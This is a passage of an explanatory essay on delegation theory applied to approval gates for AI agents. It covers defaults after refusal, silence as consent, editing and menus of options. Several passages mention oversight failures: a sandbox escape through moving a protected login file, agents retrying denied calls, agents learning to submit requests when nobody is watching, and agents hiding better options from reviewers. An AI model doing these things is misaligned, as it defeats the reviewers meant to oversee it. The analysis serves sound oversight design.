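The procedure produces a better equilibrium for the example with a default of 0. The agent asks for 0.1 when the need is below 0.1, for 0.3 when it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and for ω + 0.1 above that. The principal is just willing to accept a request for 0.1, because the need then averages 0.05, halfway between the request and the default. Her loss falls from 0.0120 to 0.0107, which is still above her loss of 0.0100 under full delegation.

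She sometimes prefers a less informative equilibrium, however. In one such equilibrium, the agent follows the same pattern up to a need of 0.8 and asks for 0.9 whenever the need is higher. She learns less about large needs, but the limit on spending corrects some of the agent's bias, and her loss falls to 0.0093. This is smaller than her loss under full delegation, even though the bias is small.

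To enforce this limit, she has to refuse a request for 0.95. Refusing is rational only if she infers from the request that the job needs less than 0.475, since above that point she prefers 0.95 to nothing. But an agent would gain from getting 0.95 instead of 0.9 only if the job needed more than 0.825. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits her strange belief because the request never occurs in equilibrium. In practice, an agent that expected her to reason sensibly would ask for 0.95 and get it. Dessein's ranking therefore holds for the most informative equilibrium, but not for every perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

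### When a gate stops bad projects

The ranking can also depend on the kinds of project the agent comes across. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto can be better than full delegation at any feasible level of disagreement. This happens if the veto leads the agent to drop low-quality projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough.

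In a simpler version of the computing example, half of all jobs need no extra capacity and the other half need 0.5. The default is still 0, and the agent still wants 0.1 more than each job needs. Under full delegation, it allocates 0.1 to each job that needs no extra capacity and 0.6 to each of the others, and the principal's loss is again 0.0100.

With an approval gate, she accepts a request for 0.6, because overspending by 0.1 is better than leaving a need unmet. When a job needs nothing, the agent cannot get its 0.1 approved, because she would know from such a small request that there was no need. Pretending that the job needed 0.5 would force the agent to spend 0.6, which is much further from its ideal of 0.1 than spending nothing is. It therefore rents nothing, and her expected loss falls to 0.0050.

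When needs are spread evenly, an agent can always present its need as a slightly larger one, so it distorts its requests. When useless jobs are clearly different from useful ones, passing off a useless job as useful isn't worth it to the agent, and the gate filters out the useless jobs. A company whose agents mostly propose either clearly useful or clearly useless purchases is closer to the second case.

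Economists have disagreed about why Marino and Dessein reached opposite conclusions. Mylovanov traced the conflict to the default, arguing that a principal who can choose the default can do at least as well with a gate as with any other arrangement. Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that the decisive difference is how likely the different states are, rather than the default. They show that changing these probabilities reverses Dessein's result even at his own high default.

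The principal's attitude to risk also affects the choice, but not always in the same direction. In Dessein's result, a very risk-averse principal may prefer full delegation even when the bias is large. Hu and Lei's *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* studies an agent whose preferences do not depend on the state. If the principal is more risk-averse than the agent about the alternatives to the status quo, a form of veto is the best arrangement she can design.

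### When the only answers are yes and no

When an agent asks to delete a database table or send an email, the decision is often just whether to do it, with no amount to choose. If the principal can only allow or stop the action, an approval gate gives her the same options as pure advice, since in both cases she hears a recommendation and then says yes or no. The difference between advice and full delegation may also disappear.

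*Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) analyses a project that is either good or bad. The agent sees a signal that is more likely to be high when the project is good. The principal and the agent lose the same amount from accepting a bad project, but the agent gains more from accepting a good one. The agent therefore recommends acceptance after some signals that the principal would consider too weak.

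Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and the principal gains 1 from accepting a good project and loses 2 from accepting a bad one. With no other information, she would reject every project. The agent gains 1 more than the principal from a good project and sees a signal between 0 and 1, with the probabilities that Garfagnini and colleagues use in their examples. The agent recommends acceptance whenever the signal is above 0.5. If the principal could see the signal herself, she would accept only projects with a signal above 0.67.

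She hears only the recommendation, so she cannot tell a signal of 0.55 from one of 0.95. If she always follows the recommendation, she gains 0.125 per project on average, compared with 0 from refusing everything and 0.167 if she could see the signals. She therefore follows it every time, which gives the same outcome as full delegation. Refusing every project is better for her only when the agent's extra gain exceeds 3.

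This differs from the example in which the agent chose how much to spend. In that example, the principal could respond to a vague message with a moderate decision, and the agent's attempts to influence that decision made its messages less informative. With only two possible decisions, there is no moderate decision for the agent to influence. Garfagnini and colleagues found that when advice is informative, it gives the same result as delegation, and when it is not, the principal does strictly better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

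Their result implies that a reviewer who knows nothing beyond the agent's recommendation adds little to a yes-or-no decision. She should approve everything the agent recommends if it is reasonably aligned, and refuse everything if it is badly biased. Even a reviewer who reads each request carefully can therefore sensibly approve them all if she has no independent information.

Garfagnini and colleagues found that the result changes if the principal sees a separate signal of the same quality as the agent's. She does better to hear the agent's recommendation and keep the final decision, because she can follow the recommendation in doubtful cases and overrule it when her own evidence is strong. This works better than deciding clear cases from her own signal and handing the rest to the agent.

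They compared this with a vote, without prior discussion, in which the project goes ahead only if both sides support it. The vote is worse than handing doubtful cases to the agent, because an agent that can count on the principal to stop some bad projects is less careful about what it supports than one that decides alone. A confirmation step could have the same effect on an agent that has learned to leave the checking to the reviewer.

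### Which arrangement wins under which conditions

When the decision is an amount and the agent's bias is known, the choice depends mostly on how large that bias is. The table shows the principal's expected loss for needs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a default of 0 at the gate and the equilibrium whose loss is b² + 2b³:

| Bias | Pure advice | Approval gate | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
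| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0560 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.1440 | 0.0900 |

Full delegation is best until the bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, the agent's excess harms the principal more than its information helps her, and she should decide without the agent. The gate beats advice until the bias is about 0.22. When the bias is small, the gate leaves her barely worse off than full delegation, so even a modest benefit that the model leaves out could justify the gate. But the model also leaves out the time she spends answering requests, which counts against it.

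The case for an approval gate is strongest when useless or harmful proposals are common and the agent cannot easily disguise them as good ones. A gate also has an advantage when the agent's bias exceeds one third of the distance between the default and the highest possible state, unless the principal is very averse to large errors. If she cannot delegate the decision fully, as may be true of a legislature, a gate can be better than advice because it gives the agent more reason to investigate before proposing anything. The case for a gate is even stronger if she can also choose the default.

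Advice is most useful when the principal has information of her own and can act on it. Garfagnini and colleagues cite a result by Ottaviani (2000) that advice can also be better than delegation when she is uncertain about the agent's bias. Suppose an agent has no bias nine times out of ten but a bias of 1 the tenth time, perhaps because someone has tampered with its instructions. Its average bias is 0.1, but her average loss under full delegation is also 0.1. That is ten times her loss with a constant bias of 0.1, and more than the 0.0833 she would lose by deciding with no information.

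## Choosing what happens after a refusal

The gate did poorly in the computing example in large part because refusing a request meant renting nothing. Mylovanov studied the case where the principal can choose this default herself. Under his veto-power principle, a gate with the right default can reproduce the outcome of any rule without payments or random choices that she could impose on the agent, including the best such rule, as long as preferences meet a certain condition. The working paper is dated January 2005, and the journal version appeared in 2008.

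### A default that works as a cap

Suppose the needs are still evenly spread and the agent's bias is still 0.1. If the principal could bind herself to any rule, the best one would let the agent spend whatever it wants up to 0.9. The agent reaches this cap when the job needs 0.8 (the working paper mistakenly puts this point at 0.9). It spends 0.9 on all jobs that need more, and since their average need is also 0.9, no other single amount would serve them better. The principal loses 0.0080 on jobs that need less than 0.8 and 0.0007 on the rest, for a total of 0.0087.

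To enforce a cap of 0.9 directly, she would have to promise not to interfere with requests below it, even though each one reveals exactly what the job needs and she would like to cut the request by 0.1. At a gate, she can get the same result without that promise by arranging for a refusal to lead to spending of 0.9.

If the request is for 0.4, she can infer that the job needs 0.3, but refusing would lead to 0.9, so she accepts. She accepts every other request below 0.9 for the same reason, since a refusal would raise spending further from what she wants. A request for exactly 0.9 leads to 0.9 whether she accepts or refuses.

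An agent whose job needs 0.95 would like to spend 1.05. If it asks for 1.05, she refuses and it gets 0.9, the same as if it had asked for 0.9. Her refusal is also sensible, even for a request of 0.95, which should never occur. Only an agent whose job needs more than 0.825 would rather have 0.95 than 0.9, and needs in that range average 0.9125, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.95. Ordinary inference is therefore enough to justify refusing, whereas with a default of 0 she could hold the agent to 0.9 only by drawing a far-fetched conclusion from a larger request.

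The general proof uses a similar comparison. For any list of permitted decisions, suppose the default is the highest one and the agent always wants a higher decision than the principal does. If the agent proposes a lower decision on the list, the agent must prefer it to the default, and so must the principal, who wants less. She can therefore accept everything on the list and refuse everything else, and the agent gains nothing by proposing a decision that is not on it.

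The best default is 1 − b, which gives the principal a loss of b² − 4b³/3. The table compares this loss with her losses when the default is 0 and under full delegation.

| Bias | Best default | Gate, best default | Gate, default 0 | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0293 | 0.0560 | 0.0400 |
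| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0540 | 0.1440 | 0.0900 |

At every bias in the table, the best gate does better than full delegation and the gate with a default of 0 does worse. Mylovanov uses this difference to reconcile his result with Dessein's, which takes the default as fixed. A gate can still do better than full delegation when its default is not exactly optimal. With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.0089 for a default of 0.95 and 0.0093 for a default of 1, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation.

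Setting the default too low is riskier than setting it too high. If the default is 0.5, a request for 0.55 reveals a need of 0.45, and the principal refuses because 0.5 is closer to that need. The agent foresees this and starts to distort its requests again.

### Why a smaller bias calls for a more extreme default

The best default is more extreme for agents that the principal trusts more. It rises from 0.70 to 0.95 as the bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05. This is because the default is also the most the agent can get, and an agent with a small bias should have a higher limit.

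Such a default could be a standard package. A company might give every job a 900-dollar machine unless the agent proposes a cheaper one and a reviewer agrees. The agent then asks for permission to spend less, and if the reviewer refuses, the job gets the 900-dollar one.

The arrangement works only if the agent does not want the standard package for small jobs. An agent that always wants as much as possible, like the school superintendents who profited from a bad default, would ask for 0.9 every time. The principal's loss would then be 0.2433, almost three times what she would lose by deciding with no information. A high default is therefore a good choice only when she has reason to believe that the agent's bias is small and some confidence that nobody has tampered with its instructions.

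### What the veto-power principle leaves open

Mylovanov calls the condition on preferences regularity. It fails if the agent wants more than the principal in some state and less than she does in some higher state. An agent that always overspends by 0.1 satisfies the condition, as does one that overreacts by spending too little on small jobs and too much on large ones. An overcautious agent that pulls every decision towards the middle violates the condition.

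Mylovanov claims that without regularity, there are rules that no gate can reproduce. In his counterexample, an overcautious agent's ideal decision in state ω is ω/2 + 1/4, and the rule lets it choose anything from 1/3 to 2/3. A default of 2/3 fails because a request for 0.65 implies that the state is 0.8, where the principal prefers 2/3 to 0.65. A default of 1/3 fails by symmetry.

But a default of 1/2 reproduces the rule. A request for 0.6 reveals a state of 0.7, and a request for 0.4 reveals a state of 0.3, so she prefers either one to the default. If she refuses everything outside the permitted range of 1/3 to 2/3, the agent cannot gain by asking for more or less than that. Mylovanov notes that a default of 1/2 would reproduce full delegation to this agent. So regularity is enough for the principle to hold, but this example doesn't show that a gate fails without it.

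The principle also guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. With a default of 0.9, there is another equilibrium in which the agent always proposes 0.9 and the principal would refuse anything less because she would infer that the need was large. Spending is then 0.9 whatever the job needs, and her loss is again 0.2433. Her inference would be backwards, since only an agent with a fairly small job would want less than 0.9, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows it. The parties can avoid this if they agree beforehand that smaller requests are welcome.

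A principal who can set a default may also be able to impose the cap itself. Mylovanov prefers a gate mainly because she has to specify only the default, while a list of permitted decisions must cover every case. He quotes Justice White's dissent from the 1983 US Supreme Court decision that struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress block decisions it had delegated. White wrote that without the veto, Congress would have to write laws covering "endless special circumstances" or abdicate its role to the executive.

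A gate can also give legal protection, because a principal may be liable for what an agent appears to have authority to do. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for an unofficial opinion in which one of its members declared a Hydrolevel product unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to discourage sales, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. The society then required opinions to be approved by someone who had not helped prepare them.

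Finally, the proof covers only rules without random choices. Once a risk-averse principal has seen a proposal, she would rather pick the better option than choose at random. But with some agents, she can learn nothing unless she does choose at random.

### When the agent wants the same thing in every state

The agent in the computing example wanted more for large jobs than for small ones, and the principal used this difference to learn the state. Some agents want the same thing in every state. A financial adviser, for example, may prefer the product with the highest commission whatever the client needs. Such an agent always picks the same option from a fixed list.

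Hu and Lei illustrate a way round this with a policy maker and a political adviser. A mild policy suits one of two equally likely states, and an aggressive policy suits the other. The policy maker gets 1 if the new policy suits the state, −3 if it does not and 0 from the status quo. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo, whatever the state. If the policy maker accepted every proposal, the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy, and the policy maker would get −1 on average. Without information about the state, the policy maker therefore does best by keeping the status quo.

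Suppose instead that the policy maker commits to always accepting the mild policy and accepting the aggressive policy half the time. The adviser now expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal and has no reason to misreport. If the adviser proposes whichever policy suits the state, the policy maker gets 1 in the mild state and an average of 1/2 in the aggressive state. Hu and Lei calculate the policy maker's overall expected payoff as 3/4.

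This requires much more commitment than Mylovanov's gate. When the adviser proposes the aggressive policy, the policy maker knows that it is right and must still refuse it half the time. If she accepts it more often, the adviser will propose it in both states. Even when she refuses it exactly half the time, the adviser is indifferent between honest and dishonest proposals, so its honesty depends on an assumption about how it breaks ties.

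Hu and Lei prove that the principal's best rule has this form if she is more risk-averse than the agent about the alternatives to the status quo. Formally, in every state, her payoff from each alternative must be a strictly concave function of the agent's payoff from it. The agent's payoffs from the alternatives must also form an unbroken range. The principal can then replace any gamble between two alternatives with a single alternative that is worth the same to the agent and more to her. She might still want a gamble between the status quo and one alternative, which is a veto used with some probability.

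When the decision is a number, the solution has a threshold. Let the state be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent's payoff is the amount it gets, or 0 after a refusal. The principal has the usual squared loss from any amount, and a refusal costs her 0.1 in every state. Hu and Lei's formulas then give the following rule:

| State | Proposal | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
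| Below 0.45 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 37% |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 56% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 66% |

The agent expects 0.32 from every row. Above the threshold, each proposal is a little smaller than the principal would like, because smaller proposals require fewer refusals to keep the agent honest. The principal's expected loss is about 0.039, less than half of the 0.083 she would expect to lose by choosing 0.5 every time.

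A rule of this kind stops working when refusals hurt the principal too much. In this example, she gains from it as long as a refusal lowers her payoff by less than 0.75. As that loss grows, she refuses less often and accepts the same amount over a wider range of states. The rule also requires that refusals hurt the agent. If they hurt the agent less, she has to refuse more often to keep it honest, and she takes the loss each time.

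### What a refusal can mean for an AI agent

Developers can use these models to assess any default by asking how much the reviewer loses by refusing and what the agent can still do afterward. The models don't supply the number to choose for a coding agent.

The simplest option is for the agent to stop. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for company AI systems in which a rejected action terminates. Stopping works well when the current situation is acceptable. But if rejecting an action also discards hours of useful work, the reviewer has a reason to approve something mediocre.

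Saving a draft reduces the work lost to a refusal. Under the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a set of rules for agents' access to tools, a server that is not allowed to carry out a request must return it as a draft with a code for the reason. Someone can then correct the draft or use it later. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) applies the idea to a whole agent, proposing that a new agent start in "shadow" mode, in which the system records the agent's output but never delivers it.

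The agent may also continue working in an isolated copy, or sandbox, where it can reach only certain files and services. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Codex, that prompt the user to widen the agent's permitted scope. If the user refuses, the agent can still edit and test within the existing limits, so the reviewer can be strict without stopping the agent's work. However, the sandbox must actually isolate the agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that run AI agents, warns that a sandbox typically blocks paths rather than files, so a command may be able to move a protected login file into a permitted folder and read it there.

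When the agent lacks a fact or the authority to proceed, the best default may be to hand the task back. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes three ways an agent can continue after it pauses: ask for the specific missing input, make one limited check, or pass the task to a person. In the last case, the agent explains what it tried, which condition it could not meet, and what the person has to decide. The framework concerns agents that stop on their own, but a reviewer who has just refused a request needs the same information.

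Some actions have already begun by the time anyone objects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each change it has made. Rollback depends on every change being reversible. A system can restore a deleted row from a copy, but it can't unsend an email.

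Explaining a refusal to the agent can also help. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested this using an automatic guardrail, rather than a person, to block tool calls that broke its rules. Agents that were told only that a call had been denied often repeated it. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. Adding feedback about the missing requirement reduced blocked calls across all five models from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later completed properly, for example after looking up the user or getting confirmation, rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent.

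Feedback had less effect on overall task success, which rose from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Explaining a refusal therefore mostly prevents pointless retries. More than nine in ten denied actions still did not go through, though some of them were rightly blocked.

Joshi also recommends that a refusal name its source, such as a person, a rule or a safety check, and state that the action did not take place. An agent that knows a person has refused has less excuse for trying the same thing another way. Joshi considers it an open question whether models will try anyway.

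### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be asleep or in a meeting, so a gate needs a rule for what happens when no one responds, as well as for refusal. In Britain, Parliament's silence on a minister's proposed rules counts as refusal under the affirmative procedure and as consent under the negative procedure.

Whether to treat silence as consent or as refusal depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that 5 per cent of unanswered requests are harmful, that a harmful action costs 10,000 dollars, and that holding up a good one costs 100 dollars. Treating silence as consent then costs an average of 500 dollars per request, while treating it as refusal costs 95 dollars. If the company can undo a harmful action for 1,000 dollars, treating silence as consent costs only 50 dollars per request and becomes the better rule.

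The share of harmful requests may not stay at 5 per cent. An attacker who controls the agent can send requests at three in the morning, and an agent trained to finish tasks may learn that requests go through more easily when nobody is watching. Even with the cheaper repair, treating silence as consent stops being the better rule once about 9 per cent of unanswered requests are harmful. Silence can therefore count as consent for actions that are easy to reverse and hard to abuse, but the rule is dangerous for other actions.

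Recent designs for AI agents mostly treat silence as refusal. *Right to History* (2026) treats a timeout as a rejection. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they run, covers actions that the system has deferred for lack of context. If time runs out, the system must deny the action by default and may never allow it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives every held action a deadline, after which the action is denied, escalated to someone else or recorded as unresolved. None of these outcomes carries out the action. These are design rules, so they show what engineers consider prudent, not how well the rules work.

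Joshi found that four of five agent programs tested have no deadline and wait without limit for a reviewer. Waiting avoids assuming an answer the reviewer never gave, but it can stall the task permanently. Joshi suggests sending a single reminder as a compromise. For scheduled jobs that nobody is watching, Joshi proposes refusing immediately and telling the agent that no one is there. The catalogue marks this rule as believed rather than tested.

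Waiting delays the agent less if it can work on something else. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and can continue with other tasks. *AARM* also lets independent actions proceed, but any action that needs the result of the held one must wait. It limits how many actions can wait at once, and the system denies new ones beyond that limit.

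A careful gate needs to run exactly the action the reviewer approved and to check that it is still appropriate, because circumstances may have changed since the agent asked. *Agent-First Tool API* meets the first need by saving the full request and resuming it unaltered. For the second, *Right to History* runs an approved action through all its checks again, and *Testing Agentic Service Systems* denies an action if someone withdrew the agent's permission while the action was on hold.

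Shahid and colleagues allow a preset answer to apply when nobody replies to a narrow question in the middle of a task. In their example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling one. The agent asks a person about it and includes the answer that will apply if no reply comes in time. This can save a full review, but the agent should not choose the preset answer, because silence would then amount to full delegation.

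The same protocol also records abstentions separately from timeouts. They call for different responses because a reviewer who abstains has looked at the request, while a timeout can mean that nobody saw it. An agent that mistakes a timeout for a considered refusal may drop a good proposal, so the result it receives should show which occurred.

### When doing nothing is costly

Stopping or refusing by default is safe only if it is safe to leave things as they are. *UPA* lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that should need a person's approval. Suppose an agent that monitors for fraud notices a thief emptying an account at night and asks to block it. If nobody answers and the default is to do nothing, the thief takes the rest of the money.

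A bad default weakens the gate even when the reviewer is awake. She may know that a permanent block is excessive, but if her only alternative is to leave the account open, she'll approve the block. The veto then gives her little protection against an agent that goes too far, and in Hu and Lei's model it becomes worthless to her once the outcome of a refusal is bad enough.

The remedy is a default that limits the harm from waiting. For the bank, this could be a hold on outgoing transfers until morning, which the agent may impose without asking and any employee can lift. The reviewer can then refuse the permanent block without leaving the money exposed, and if she sleeps through the request, an honest customer loses access for only a few hours. The bank has to authorise the hold in advance and should limit how often the agent can use it, because the ability to freeze any account at will gives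 the agent a lot of power without approval.

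## Letting the principal edit a proposal or choose among several

Many approval screens put an "edit" button beside "accept" and "refuse". A reviewer who thinks a request for 600 dollars of computing capacity is 100 dollars too high can then change the figure herself. The agent knows she can do this, which affects what it proposes, so adding the button could have drawbacks even though she can ignore it.

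### How editing changes the proposals

In the computing example with a bias of 0.1 and the best default, 0.9, the principal can infer what the job needs from any request below 0.9. The principal accepts the extra 0.1 because refusing would raise spending to 0.9.

Suppose she may also impose 0.5. She infers from a request for 0.6 that the job needs 0.5, so she cuts the request to 0.5. She would do the same with any request between 0.5 and 0.7, because in each case what the job needs is closer to 0.5 than to the request.

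An agent whose job needs 0.56 would like to spend 0.66. If it asks for 0.66, it gets 0.5, so it asks for 0.7 instead. Every agent with a need between 0.5 and 0.6 has the same reason to ask for 0.7. But the average need among these agents is well below 0.6, so the principal would cut that request too, unless agents with larger needs also ask for 0.7.

In one equilibrium, the agent asks for 0.5 when the need is between 0.4 and 0.5, for 0.7 when it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and for 0.9 when it is higher. The principal accepts all these requests without editing them. Even so, having the option to edit raises her expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0100, the same as under full delegation. The agent's loss also rises, from 0.0027 to 0.0040.

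Mylovanov proved a general version of this result (his Proposition 5) for evenly spread states and a constant bias. To get the best outcome from the agent, the principal must give up the power to impose any decision that she wants the agent to be able to make, except the highest one. In the example, she can keep the power to impose 0.9 or higher, but not 0.5. If she can impose any decision, the agent's proposal is only advice, as it is to a legislature under an open rule, and her loss is 0.0308.

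In this model, a gate with a suitable default can also give the principal everything that editing can. If the agent can predict that she will change 0.6 to 0.5, it may as well propose 0.5. Mylovanov uses this idea to turn any equilibrium with editing into an equilibrium of a gate. For example, under pure advice with a bias of 0.1, she chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". With a default of 0.65, the agent can propose either amount directly, and she accepts it.

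These results assume an agent that foresees the edits. An AI agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones may not foresee them. But if its developers train it on the outcomes of its requests, it could learn to ask for more when reviewers tend to cut what it asks for.

### When the reviewer knows something the agent does not

The principal often knows things that the agent doesn't, but the argument against editing also assumes that the principal learns everything relevant from the proposal. Wang and colleagues argue that a user's instructions to an AI agent leave out facts about the user's circumstances, aims and tolerance for risk, and that no model, however capable, can supply facts it was never given.

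Suppose the job in the computing example may need an extra 400 dollars because of a contract that only the principal knows about, and the agent thinks the chance of this is one half. If the agent decides alone, it adds 200 dollars for the contract and its usual 100 dollars. It then overspends by 300 dollars if the extra money isn't needed and underspends by 100 if it is, so the principal's expected loss is 0.0500. If she edits freely, the agent's messages are as vague as under pure advice, but she allows for the contract correctly and her expected loss falls to 0.0308. On these assumptions, editing beats full delegation once the uncertain extra need is more than about 290 dollars.

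At an approval gate, the principal can use what she knows only by switching to the default. If the job needs 0.7, the request is for 0.4, and the default is 0.9, switching doesn't help her much.

But she could also tell the agent about the contract before it makes a proposal, which would reduce her loss under full delegation to 0.0100. She has no reason to lie, because hiding a real need for 400 dollars would leave the job 300 dollars short, while honesty would lead to an overspend of only 100 dollars.

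Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agent systems look for ambiguities in a task and ask the user about them before the agent starts. They cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success on underspecified software tasks by up to 74 per cent. This is evidence for asking questions rather than for letting users edit proposals, but both give the agent information it lacks.

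The reason for an edit therefore matters. Routinely cutting every budget by 10 per cent gives the agent an incentive to distort its next request, but correcting a wrong customer name or adding a fact the agent could not have known does not. A reviewer who wants to allow corrections and added facts but discourage routine cuts could make only some fields editable, or send the proposal back with the missing fact and let the agent revise it.

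### Offering a range instead of a single proposal

An agent that doesn't know what the principal wants can also let her choose from a menu. In the earlier example, the default was 0, the principal's ideal was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent gained 1 − (1 − x)² from an outcome of x. Its best single offer was 2/3, which she refused one time in three.

Suppose the agent offers every amount from 0 to 1. She picks her ideal, m, and never has a reason to refuse. The agent's average gain is the average of 1 − (1 − m)², which is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. Both sides do better than with a single offer:

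| What the agent does | Agent's average gain | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one offer | 0.593 | 0.296 |
| Makes one offer after hearing a threat or a go-ahead | 0.621 | 0.311 |
| Offers the whole range from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Knows her ideal and makes one offer | 0.833 | 0.250 |

Leaving gaps in the menu does not help the agent push the principal towards higher amounts. If it removes everything between 0.4 and 0.6, a principal with an ideal of 0.55 moves up to 0.6, but one with an ideal of 0.45 moves down to 0.4. The two kinds are equally common, so the average outcome stays the same while the outcomes become more spread out. A fall in the outcome hurts this agent more than an equal rise helps it, so its average gain from principals in that range drops from 0.747 to 0.740.

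Kartik and colleagues worked out when the full range is the agent's best choice. Let F(m) be the probability that her ideal is below m, and let f(m) be the corresponding density. Let u be the agent's payoff, and let κ be the smallest value of −u″ between 0 and 1, which is larger the more the payoff curve bends. The full range is best if

κF(m) − u′(m)f(m)

never falls as m rises from 0 to 1. In the example, this expression equals 4m − 2, so the condition holds. It also holds whenever high ideals are no more likely than low ones, and whenever the agent is sufficiently averse to risk. Under these conditions, the agent could not do better even by offering her gambles.

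The result also holds only if her ideal could be as low as the default. If the agent knows her ideal is at least 0.2, it has no reason to offer anything below 0.4, because she would accept 0.4.

At the opposite extreme, an agent that values every extra unit equally and thinks the principal is more likely to have a high ideal than a low one should offer only its own ideal. Between the extremes, the agent often does best to offer the upper part of the range. Kartik and colleagues prove this for agents with linear or squared losses and for many common distributions of the principal's ideal, including the normal.

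For example, suppose the density of her ideal is 2m, so an ideal of 0.8 is twice as likely as one of 0.4. The agent in the table then does best by offering everything from 0.5 to 1. She refuses only if her ideal is below 0.25, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. The agent's gain is 0.839, slightly more than the 0.833 it would get by offering the full range.

The agent therefore offers a principal less choice when it expects her to agree with it. Usually, a principal gives an expert more freedom when they agree more closely. The pattern is reversed here because the agent is only trying to avoid a refusal.

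Kartik and colleagues suggest that Congress did something like this in 2007. It passed an Iraq war funding bill that set a deadline of April 2008 for American troops to withdraw. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the Democrats lacked the votes to override him. The bill that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that left him more discretion. The case fits the theory, though a legislature may also give a president discretion because he knows more about the war.

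#### Why a menu can beat a warning

The informative equilibrium in Matthews's model of veto threats has the same outcome as a two-item menu of the agent's ideal and a compromise of 0.586. A range does better because the agent gives up less by compromising. If the agent slightly lowers the single compromise, every principal who would have taken the original compromise gets less, including some who would have preferred more. If the agent lowers the bottom of a range, principals with higher ideals still choose higher amounts.

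As a result, the lowest amount in the agent's best range is below both the compromise and the best single offer. Kartik and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the agent gains on average from offering this range, and the principal does at least as well as with cheap talk, whatever her ideal.

The agent must commit to the menu. When the principal picks 0.3, she reveals that she would have accepted 0.6, and an agent that could then withdraw the menu would offer her 0.6 instead. The agent also learns from a refusal. If she refuses a menu that runs from 0.5 to 1, her ideal is below 0.25, and the agent may want to return with a lower offer. The full range avoids this second problem because she never refuses it.

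A menu can also mislead by omitting options. Kartik and colleagues discuss a salesperson who earns more commission on better products and may show a customer only those. The customer can refuse to buy but cannot choose a product she never sees. An AI agent that offers three versions of a plan may likewise have left out the cheapest, so being offered three versions doesn't prove that the agent considered everything.

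Courts sometimes restrict this power. In American criminal trials, the doctrine of lesser-included offences lets a jury convict a defendant of a less serious crime that forms part of the one charged, such as manslaughter in a murder case. In the model, this forces the prosecutor to offer the jury the full range of options. The doctrine has no effect if the prosecutor fears an acquittal enough to offer that range anyway.

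### When the agent decides which project to put forward

The principal can judge a proposal correctly and still not know what else the agent could have proposed. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), the principal can verify the characteristics of the project the agent chooses, but she doesn't know which other projects were available. She therefore sets rules about which projects she will permit. An earlier version, *A model of delegated project choice with application to merger policy*, applies the idea to competition law, where an authority can examine a proposed merger but may not know which other mergers the firm could have proposed.

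Rasmusen took up the idea in a short online note, *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*. Project A gives the agent 9 and the principal 10, and is always available. Project B gives the agent 7 and the principal 100, but is available only 70 per cent of the time. Only the agent knows whether B is available. The agent can hide B but cannot lie about a project it proposes. If neither project goes ahead, both get 0.

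In software, A could be a quick patch and B a proper repair that takes the agent longer. If the principal accepts any proposal, the agent always proposes the patch, and she gets 10. If she refuses every patch, the agent proposes the repair whenever it can, and she gets 70 on average.

She can do slightly better by accepting A half the time. The agent then expects 4.5 from proposing A, so it still prefers to propose B when B is available.

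| Rule | Principal's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 10 | 9 |
| Always refuse A | 70 | 4.9 |
| Accept A half the time | 71.5 | 6.25 |

She could accept A up to seven times in nine without giving the agent a reason to hide B. At that rate, her average payoff would be about 72.3.

This rule is hard to keep. If the agent believes her announcement that she will refuse A but proposes A anyway, she can infer that B is not available. Accepting A then gets her 10 and refusing gets her nothing, so she is tempted to make an exception. But if the agent expects an exception, it will propose A even when B is available, and her payoff falls back to 10. Accepting A only half the time doesn't solve this, because she still has to turn down 10 whenever she refuses.

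She could hand the decision to someone instructed to refuse all patches, or have software reject them automatically. Always refusing A is better than accepting everything only if B is available often enough, which in this example means more than 10 per cent of the time.

Asking the agent to list its options does not help here. If it listed both projects, the principal would choose B and the agent would get 7 instead of 9, so it lists only A and lets her assume there was nothing else. A menu helps when the agent is unsure what she wants, but here it knows she wants B.

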